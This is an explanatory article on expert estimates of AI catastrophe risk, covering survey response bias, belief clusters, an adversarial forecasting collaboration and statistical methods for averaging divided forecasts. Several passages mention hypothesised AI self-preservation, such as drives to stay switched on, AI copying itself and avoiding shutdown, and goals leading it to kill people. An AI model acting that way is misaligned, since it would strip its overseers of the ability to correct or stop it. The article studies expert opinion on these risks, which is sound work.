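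People outside a field may also infer a high probability from experts' concern. In October 2005, ahead of a meeting on avian flu, researchers asked public health experts and technology experts how likely the H5N1 virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%, but a minority gave higher figures, as did the technology experts. *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests the technology experts had seen how worried the specialists were and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10% chance was enough to worry the specialists, given how many of those infected they expected to die. An audience that comes to hear about extinction could easily make the same inference.

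### Researchers who didn't reply

Critics of the ESPAI, by contrast, think worried people are overrepresented in it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from early 2024, collected their complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, because many came from what he called an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and some required him to assume that human-level AI will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed to funding from groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it's important to know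 whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

AI Impacts has since answered the charge of bias. It pointed to the vague wording of its invitations and noted that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest. The median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people already alarmed about AI can't be responsible for that figure.

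This reply addresses the worried people who might have rushed to take part. It is less convincing about sceptics who stayed away, because someone like Dietterich has thought about the subject and rejected the framing. How much their absence could affect the results depends on how many there were.

Dietterich read the questions and then left, which must have been fairly rare. In 2023, 2,778 people answered the survey and 492 opened it but answered nothing. Even if all 492 had answered 0%, the new median would be the 41st percentile of the actual answers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile is still 5%, so the new median would probably be 5% or slightly lower.

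People who ignored the e-mail because of their opinions are harder to count. In 2024 AI Impacts let those who declined say why, and two of the 12 who gave a reason mentioned objections to what such research leads to. From this it guessed that opinion might explain something like 10% of refusals, though it called that unlikely and said the effect would be small anyway. But about 15,700 people with working addresses didn't respond in 2023, and a tenth of them is nearly 1,600, more than half the number who took part. If those 1,600 had all answered 0%, the share giving at least 10% on the general question would fall from 47% to 30%, and the median would drop to around 1%. That is a worst case based on 12 replies, and some people may refuse for the opposite reason. Still, it shows that when only 15% respond, the median could change even if only a modest share of the others stayed away because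 of their opinions.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior people were more likely to answer the survey, and Grace and colleagues confirmed it. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Their opinions were similar, though, with 59% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply, at 84% of the average rate. Respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice the figure for Europe and North America, so better coverage of Asia would have raised the estimates.

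## Do the low and high figures come from two schools of thought?

Wording, rounding and selection can all affect the estimates, but the low and high ones could also come from two ways of thinking about AI. People who see AI as a tool, however powerful, might well give a lower p(doom) than people who expect it to act on its own goals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how the risk of catastrophe should affect economic planning, divides AI experts into these two camps, based on a survey by Severin Field.

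### Two sets of beliefs

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked them how much they agreed with nine statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

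Three of the statements make up Field's "AI as a controllable tool" view: future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Two others make up the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view: drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who agreed with one statement in a set tended to agree with the others in it. Those who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety.

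Field tested that knowledge with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the term at least fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Field's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it. Among people who knew little about "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

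Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate the risks was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

### Clusters of statements and clusters of people

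Despite the paper's title, Field reports no question that asked for a probability. Linking the "tool" view to a low p(doom) and the "agent" view to a high one is therefore an inference, and it can be wrong for either view. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI in 200 years might answer 1% for this century, while someone who thinks AI will always be a tool might answer 10% because people could use it to start a war.

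The clusters are also groups of statements rather than people. Field drew a network in which a line joins two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and the tool beliefs and agent beliefs form separate parts of it. But answers can be correlated without respondents falling into two camps, just as arm length and leg length are closely correlated although people don't divide into a long-limbed group and a short-limbed one. To test for camps, Field would have had to group the respondents and check whether few people fell in between.

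The published averages suggest that many people held views between the two supposed worldviews. Forty-three percent agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both, even though each statement comes from a different worldview.

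The answers weren't spread out enough for two extreme camps, either. The standard deviation ran from 1.0 to 1.3 across the nine statements. It would be 2 if half of a group chose 1 and the other half chose 5, and 1.4 if the answers were spread evenly over the five options. There could still be a milder split between "disagree" and "agree", which averages can't rule out.

The contrast between occupations depends on very few people. Every average Field gives for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, rounded to two decimal places, so there were almost certainly seven of them. Most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work. On the statement about turning AIs off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. On whether self-preservation drives will emerge, the belief that best defines the "agent" view, the averages were 3.71 and 3.35. The two groups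 seem to disagree more about whether people can control AI than about whether it will have drives.

### What happened when the two sides talked

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought people with low and high estimates together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project as an adversarial collaboration. Participants debated on an online forum, held moderated one-to-one calls with someone from the other side, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

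The sceptical group was 11 people who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group was 11 researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The organisers counted extinction as an existential catastrophe, and also a collapse that left the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

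Choosing people this way guarantees two clusters, because it leaves out anyone whose estimate is between 1% and 10%. That range contains both the XPT's median for AI experts (3%) and the ESPAI's median for AI researchers (5%). The project can show why people with very different estimates disagree, but not how many people hold low or high estimates.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
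|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

Even so, the two groups' ranges nearly met by the end, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%. The medians were still 5.3 log-odds units apart, but the lowest and highest sceptics were 9.9 units apart. Some sceptics therefore differed more from each other than the typical sceptic did from the typical concerned participant.

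Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had reacted more to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The debate seems to have persuaded few people, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics had read a series of essays making the case for concern and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore seems a poor explanation for their scepticism, at least among these 11 people.

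### Where the gap came from

Disagreements about the next few years explained little of the gap between the groups. The question whose answer would bring them closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, mostly because the concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk slightly if no such finding were made.

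Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant at 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people in every relevant respect, how likely it was to develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

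The size of the gap depended heavily on the event and the deadline. The last column below converts each pair of medians to log-odds.

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final answers) | 0.12% | 20% | 5.3 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 3.8 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 1.9 |
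| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.4 |

The very bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The same 22 people appear to form two schools in the top row but almost one in the bottom row. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the following centuries.

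Selection explains part of the pattern in the table. The organisers chose people for their answers to a question much like the one in the top row, so the gap should be largest there. Selection is a weaker explanation for the gap on economic growth. The sceptics put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 at between 0.1% and 11.2%, while the concerned group put it at between 15% and 75%. Nobody had chosen participants for their views on growth, so their opinions about AI do seem to be connected across subjects.

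But they disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would have no effect. The concerned group split five to six. Some took rapid growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

Many participants also expected to change their estimates if people like themselves did. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would suggest new evidence, not because people want to fit in. Either way, much of the group would move in the same direction at once.

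### Chains of steps

Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in turn, while some of the concerned group argued that survival would require many things to go right.

If a catastrophe requires six steps, its probability is the product of the six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives every step 90% arrives at

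0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

and someone who gives every step 60% arrives at

0.6⁶ ≈ 5%

Both think each step is more likely than not, but their estimates differ by a factor of 11. That gap is 3.1 units in log-odds, most of the 3.9-unit gap between the low and high groups of public figures.

It matters even more whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to survival. If survival requires six things to go right and each has a 60% chance, humanity survives with a probability of 5% and p(doom) is 95%. If catastrophe instead requires six things to go wrong and each has a 60% chance, p(doom) is 5%. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether people could recover from a failure at one stage. If they usually could, a catastrophe takes several failures and the sceptics' version is closer. If a single failure would be final, survival takes success at every stage.

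Estimates built from a chain of steps can form one cluster or two, depending on how each person's answers to different steps are related. Suppose everyone gives each of the six steps a probability of either 90% or 60%, and the two answers are equally common overall. The table shows the resulting estimates and the share of people who reach each one, under three assumptions.

| Steps given 90% | p(doom) | Unrelated answers | Two camps | One continuum |
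|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 7% | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 16% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| 4 | 24% | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 35% | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| 6 | 53% | 2% | 9% | 10% |

In the "unrelated" column, a person's answer to one step doesn't help predict their answer to the next. High and low answers mostly cancel out, so overall estimates tend to fall in the middle, and only about 3% fall at either end.

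In the "two camps" column, half the people choose 90% three times out of four and the other half choose it one time in four. This produces two peaks, at one step and at five. In the "one continuum" column, each person's probability of choosing 90% is drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1.5, so middling probabilities are the most common. This produces a single broad peak.

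In both of these columns, the correlation between a person's answers to any two steps is 0.25, the threshold Field used to connect two beliefs in the network. Two camps and a continuum can produce the same correlations, so Field's network can't show which one exists. The dip in the "two camps" column is shallow enough that a survey of 111 people could easily miss it. A histogram in percentages would make it even harder to see because it spreads out the higher estimates.

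If each person's answers were either all low or all high, the estimates would split clearly, with half the people at 5% and half at 53%. A general outlook could push real answers in that direction, because it would affect someone's answers to several steps at once. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group often started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has led to the extinction of others.

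### ‘Dissolving’ AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, also uses a chain of conditional probabilities, but treats each one as uncertain. Combining many possible values for these probabilities gave a large set of synthetic forecasts. Most were low, because one small probability makes the whole product small, however large the others are.

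Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, and he thought we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* summarized the results as a 33.2% chance that the risk is under 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is over 35%.

That reader distinguished the spread of possible risks from Bates's use of their geometric mean as the best estimate. The spread doesn't justify that choice. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 1% or 50%. The probability of catastrophe is then 25.5%, the ordinary average, while the geometric mean is about 7%. In Bates's own figures, a 7.6% chance of a risk above 35% contributes at least about 2.7 percentage points, which is already more than the best estimate of 1.6%.

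Other readers objected that Bates had assumed the structure of the chain was correct. A list of steps describes one route to catastrophe, and any other route adds to the total risk. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain is badly wrong and the true risk is 50%, that alone adds about five percentage points. Bates accepted that uncertainty about the structure matters as well as uncertainty about the steps.

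The objection to the geometric mean doesn't undermine his claim that low-risk worlds are more likely than high-risk ones. But that claim is little evidence about whether people form two schools, because his spread describes possible levels of risk, not the opinions of individuals. If a simulation draws each step separately, it can combine a pessimist's answer to one step with an optimist's answer to the next. The output would then look like the "unrelated" column above, even if everyone who supplied the numbers belonged to one of two camps.

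### Views that fit neither school

Some people take advanced AI seriously without seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts because both treat AI as something like a separate species.

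In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They put themselves high on both. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see alignment as only one of many defences, and society's resilience as the most neglected.

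They describe people who are high on the first axis and low on the second as technological determinists, who think superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. Many AI chief executives are in this group, and so are some of the industry's strongest critics. People can evidently agree on what AI will do and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Amodei, who has predicted a century's progress within a few years, puts the risk at 25%, while Yudkowsky puts it above 95%.

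*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, breaks down the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Someone could accept the doomers' facts about how fast AI is improving but reject their account of how it would cause a catastrophe. Sorting people into only two schools would often misclassify someone with that mix of views.

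People with the same high estimate can also respond differently to the same news, depending on whether they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe or nobody will. If the only way to avoid a catastrophe is to prevent it, then

p(doom) = 1 − P(preventable) × P(prevented, given that it is preventable)

A pessimist about the technology might see a 20% chance that catastrophe can be prevented, and a 100% chance that it will be if it can. A pessimist about politics might put those chances at 100% and 20%. Both have a p(doom) of 80%. If governments then took the problem so seriously that the political pessimist raised the second probability to 60%, their p(doom) would fall to 40%. The technological pessimist's would stay at 80%, because they had already assumed governments would do everything they could.

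In the adversarial collaboration, one member of the concerned group halved an estimate of 60%, partly because growing public concern had made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2% if experts chosen by the group agreed by 2030 that there was a workable theoretical solution to alignment. The median participant in each group gave this a 5% chance of happening, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast if it did.

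## Does the mean misrepresent what experts think?

People average expert estimates either to describe what experts believe or to get a single probability to act on. Suppose half of a panel puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% and the other half puts it at 80%. The mean is 41%, but nobody on the panel thinks the risk is about 41%. Someone who has to decide now, and has no idea which half is right, could still reasonably treat the risk as 41%.

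### Three kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean. If n people give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. With equal weights it is the ordinary mean.

The median uses only the middle answer, or the middle two.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

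O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

P = O/(1 + O)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the log-odds. On the divided panel, 2% is odds of 1 to 49 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Their product is 4/49, and the square root of that is 2/7. Odds of 2 to 7 are a probability of 2/9, or about 22%.

The table shows what happens to each average on a panel of 100 people as more of them hold the high view.

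| People at 80% (the rest at 2%) | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 30 | 25.4% | 9.0% | 2% |
| 49 | 40.2% | 21.3% | 2% |
| 51 | 41.8% | 23.1% | 80% |
| 70 | 56.6% | 45.1% | 80% |
| 90 | 72.2% | 70.2% | 80% |

When two people change sides and the high camp grows from 49 people to 51, the median jumps by 78 points, while the other two averages move by less than two. The median doesn't move anywhere else, even though the mean quadruples as the high camp grows from 10 people to 49.

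When 90 of 100 people estimate 2%, the median describes the panel well, except for the other ten. When the panel is evenly split, none of the three describes it well, and an accurate summary needs two numbers, one for each half.

### The case for the mean

The mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from everyone's answers. On the evenly split panel, 41% is 39 points from every answer, so the average squared distance is 39² = 1,521. For 22% it is 1,882, and for 2% it is 3,042. The median minimises the average distance without squaring. On the split panel every number from 2% to 80% does this equally well, which is why the median is so unstable there. The geometric mean of odds minimises the average squared distance in log-odds. Each average is the centre of the answers by some measure, but it can still be far from all of them.

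The mean also has a guarantee as a forecast. Count the outcome as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and measure a forecast's error as the square of its distance from the outcome. Then

error of the mean = average error of the individuals − variance of their answers

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. On the split panel, the variance is 0.39², or 0.152. If the catastrophe happens, the 2% camp has a squared error of 0.960 and the 80% camp has one of 0.040, which average 0.500. The mean's squared error is 0.59², or 0.348, which is lower by exactly the variance. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the individual squared errors average 0.320 and the mean's is 0.168, again lower by 0.152.

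Whatever happens, then, following the mean is better than following a panel member picked at random, but not better than following the half of the panel that turns out to be right. If there is no catastrophe, the 2% camp's error is 0.0004, hundreds of times smaller than the mean's. The theorem is pure arithmetic, so it would hold even if the panel had chosen its numbers at random. Disagreement doesn't make a crowd accurate, because wider disagreement usually raises the average individual error too. The theorem is a reason to act on the mean when we can't tell good forecasters from bad ones.

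### The case for the geometric mean of odds

The main complaint against the mean is that it barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the mean is 5.05%. If the second expert says 0.01% instead, the mean falls only to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 1.0% to 0.3%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an advantage if the second expert has good reasons for such a low estimate.

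Forecasting evidence slightly favours the geometric mean of odds. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. It also beat both on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. With every forecaster weighted equally, its Brier score there (the average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean of odds. So whose answers count, and how old they are, may matter more than which formula combines them. In the encyclopedia's list of named people, an estimate from 2011 counts as much as one from 2026.

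A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post that defends the mean, offered a reason for this pattern. The reader simulated experts who all watched the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest were the best informed and tended to give the most extreme forecasts, so a rule that gave extreme forecasts more weight did better.

This probably doesn't carry over to p(doom). Metaculus forecasters answer questions that resolve, and many keep following the news until then. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, and someone who gives one in a billion may have thought no harder than someone who gives 1%. Two replies to the LessWrong post use the same ten estimates to show that the better average depends on whether the outlier knows more than the others. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million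 and a tenth wrongly says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. In the other reply, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

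### What a single 0% does

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which has odds of zero, makes the pooled estimate 0% however many other people disagree. An answer of 100% likewise makes it 100%, and if a group includes both, the geometric mean is undefined. This is true of the 2023 ESPAI, where answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%.

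Two of the 37 public estimates, those of Marc Andreessen and Grady Booch, are 0%. The ordinary mean of the list is 36%, and replacing the zeros with any small number would hardly change it. The geometric mean of odds, however, depends heavily on how the zeros are handled.

| Treatment of the public list | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Keep the two zeros | 0% |
| Replace them with one in a billion | 14% |
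| Replace them with one in a million | 19% |
| Replace them with one in a thousand | 25% |
| Leave both people out | 32% |
| Raise everything below 1% to 1%, and lower everything above 99% to 99% | 28% |
| Do the same at 10% and 90% | 34% |

Taken literally, Booch's remark about oxygen implies a probability so small that the combined estimate of a crowd of any realistic size would still be practically zero.

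Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same problem with the ESPAI's questions about when AI will be able to do all human work. For nearly every year, many respondents' probabilities were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Adamczewski tried capping extreme answers, as in the last two rows of the table, and found that the ordinary mean roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%. Using the mean is therefore a bit like treating anyone who is more than 90% sure as only 90% sure. Adamczewski thought that too strict, because the survey had asked some people for dates at the 10% and 90% levels. Those caps would be stricter still for extinction, since more than half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Adamczewski didn't recommend a capped figure as a headline result either, because the choice of cap is subjective and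 has a large effect.

### Requirements that no average can meet together

Statisticians and philosophers have also compared these rules by asking what any sensible way of combining opinions should do. Genest and Zidek surveyed this literature in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), and the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have reviewed it more recently.

One requirement for a method of combining estimates is that its figures for the parts of doom should add up to its figure for doom as a whole. Suppose one person's 2% chance of doom consists of a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that humanity survives but permanently loses control, while another person's 80% consists of 10% and 70%. The means are 5.5% for extinction and 35.5% for loss of control, which add up to 41%, the mean for doom as a whole. The geometric means of odds are 3.2% and 13.3%, which add up to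 16.5%, but the same method gives 22% for doom as a whole. A committee that used the geometric mean of odds would therefore get a different figure depending on whether it asked about doom directly or about its parts.

The first objection in *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Its example has three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The median does worse, with 25% each and a total of 75%. One reader replied that the results can simply be scaled up until they add to 100%. The author answered that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

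The objection has quite strong mathematical support. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, the group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, and the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. Then the group's probability must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities (a linear pool), with the same weights for every event.

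If everyone agrees on how strongly a piece of news counts for or against a catastrophe, it also shouldn't matter whether they revise their estimates before or after combining them. Suppose two experts estimate 10% and 50%, and then get news that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives 25%, which the news raises to 75%. If the experts revise first, they move to 50% and 90%, and the geometric mean of those odds also gives 75%. With the ordinary mean, the order does matter. The mean of the original estimates is 30%, which the news raises to 79%, but the mean of the revised estimates is 70%.

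Christian Genest showed in 1984 that only a rule that follows a single expert and ignores the rest can satisfy both requirements. Anyone who combines p(doom) estimates therefore has to decide which requirement matters more, and the purpose of the average seems the best guide. In a one-off summary of survey answers about several outcomes, it would be odd if the averaged probabilities didn't add up. A panel that will revise its estimate every few months has more reason to care about how the average responds to new evidence.

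Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a procedure that gives everyone a say, but not as the best way to arrive at the truth. For that, they prefer a geometric rule when people share the same information and a rule that multiplies the evidence when each person has private information. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that brings them down to 25%. Together they have more evidence than either has alone, so the right answer is 10%, whereas any average of their estimates would be 25%. Few p(doom) estimates rest on separate evidence like this, because most people who give one have read much the same arguments. Counting each estimate as fresh evidence would make a group far too confident.

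### One number to act on

For decisions, the mean has an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in axioms. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, someone who thinks the two halves of the panel are equally likely to be right expects to lose

½ × 2% × L + ½ × 80% × L = 41% × L

This is what the mean gives. Someone who used 22% would reject a precaution that removed the risk at a cost of 30% of L, even though that is less than the expected loss. Averaging in log-odds also lets one very confident sceptic outweigh everyone else. If one of two experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the danger isn't negligible just because the other puts it at one in a trillion.

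This works because the expected loss rises in a straight line with the probability. Where it doesn't, the mean can be badly wrong. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is about 90% if the first is right and almost zero if the second is, so the average is about 45%. But the mean yearly risk is 5.05%, and a century at that rate leaves a chance of only about 0.6%. The safe approach is to work out the consequences of each expert's view before averaging them. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has interviewed climate and energy experts about their uncertainty for decades, likewise says in the 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that experts' distributions should never be combined if they will feed into a non-linear model.

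### Should anyone average divided experts?

The calculation above gives each half of the panel an equal chance of being right because each has half the people. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objected to this step because the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. If a sceptical professor trains 20 students who adopt the same view and enter the field, a headcount would give scepticism more weight even though the evidence against catastrophe hasn't grown.

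This objection is especially serious for p(doom), because headcounts depend so much on who is asked. The mean is 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the general ESPAI question, 34% among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 and 36% on the public list. Those differences reflect whom the surveys invited and whom the list's editors chose as much as evidence about AI. Morgan doesn't try to recruit a representative group. He thinks most elicitation aims to cover the range of responsible opinion, so he makes sure to include every major school of thought. A panel chosen this way can show which views exist, but not how common each one is among experts.

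Morgan generally prefers to show the range of judgments rather than combine them. If experts have very different models of how the world works, he says, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". The sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had such different models, since they disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long chains of theoretical argument.

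In climate science, individual experts' answers have differed visibly from a consensus statement. In 2007 Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues published interviews with 12 climate scientists about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Assuming 4°C of warming by 2100, eight of the 12 saw a real chance that it would collapse, and three put the chance above 40%. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called an abrupt change in the circulation this century "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 10%. The two aren't directly comparable, because the panel wasn't assuming so much warming. Still, a reader of the panel's statement wouldn't guess that some specialists thought the chance of a collapse could be above 40%. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan uses the study to show how much individual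 answers can differ from a consensus, and suggests that the panel's authors record their own judgments before working on a joint one.

Morgan also raises a more basic doubt, that experts in some subjects know a great deal and still can't predict anything. He thinks this is more likely the more a question depends on how people and societies behave. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on companies, governments and voters as well as on the technology. If nobody has predictive skill, neither an average nor a range of estimates is much evidence about the risk, though both still describe opinion.

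The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who reviewed methods of combining judgments in 1999, take a more favourable view. They see combining as a way to summarise the available information for people who have to make a decision, and they don't think one method is best in every case. Their position has a good argument behind it, which is that refusing to choose weights doesn't avoid them. If the high camp on the divided panel gets a weight of w, the linear pool is

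P = 2% + 78% × w

A precaution that costs 30% of L is worth taking if P is above 30%, which means w is above 36%. A government's choice to take or decline it therefore implies a judgment about whether the high camp has at least a 36% chance of being right. If the government states the weight it used, other people can at least dispute it.

Many decisions come out the same way for both camps, so their disagreement matters less than it seems. Instead of combining the experts' estimates, Keith suggests working through the decision separately for each expert to see whether the answer changes. Both camps would pay 1% of L to remove the risk, and neither would pay 90%. How much weight each camp deserves matters only for costs between 2% and 80% of L. That range is wide, but much of what governments have considered so far, such as safety testing and incident reporting, would cost a tiny fraction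 of what an existential catastrophe would.

### The 5% headline

News coverage of the ESPAI turned a summary figure into a claim about what experts think. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, the headlines were all variations on the statement that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* was typical.

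The 5% is the median answer, but "researchers say" makes it sound like a finding they agreed on. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which the headline leaves out. Gizmodo's first sentence gives a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the survey asked about losing control in a separate question, and the median answer to that one was 10%. A caption further down says that "some researchers" gave this at least a 10% chance, when 51% did.

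A newspaper could have used the same answers to report that researchers see, on average, a 16% chance. That figure is more than three times the median, and it describes the respondents less well, because more than half of them answered 5% or below. The mean also depends heavily on the high answers, including any from people who typed 50 to mean that they had no idea. If there is room for only one number, the median is the better choice, since many people actually gave that answer.

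But the median doesn't show how many respondents gave the high estimates that pull up the mean. Scientific American's statement that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more is more accurate than the headlines it describes, and if anything too cautious. Since the 45th percentile was also 5%, at least 55% gave 5% or more. Adding that 47% gave 10% or more would show readers that nearly half put the risk at least twice as high as the headline figure.

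Adamczewski similarly recommends summarizing the survey's forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work by giving the median probability for a year and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Adamczewski is more confident about this than about any choice of average. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the median is 20%, and the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 60%. A reader who sees only the 20% would probably assume that all the experts think the event is unlikely.

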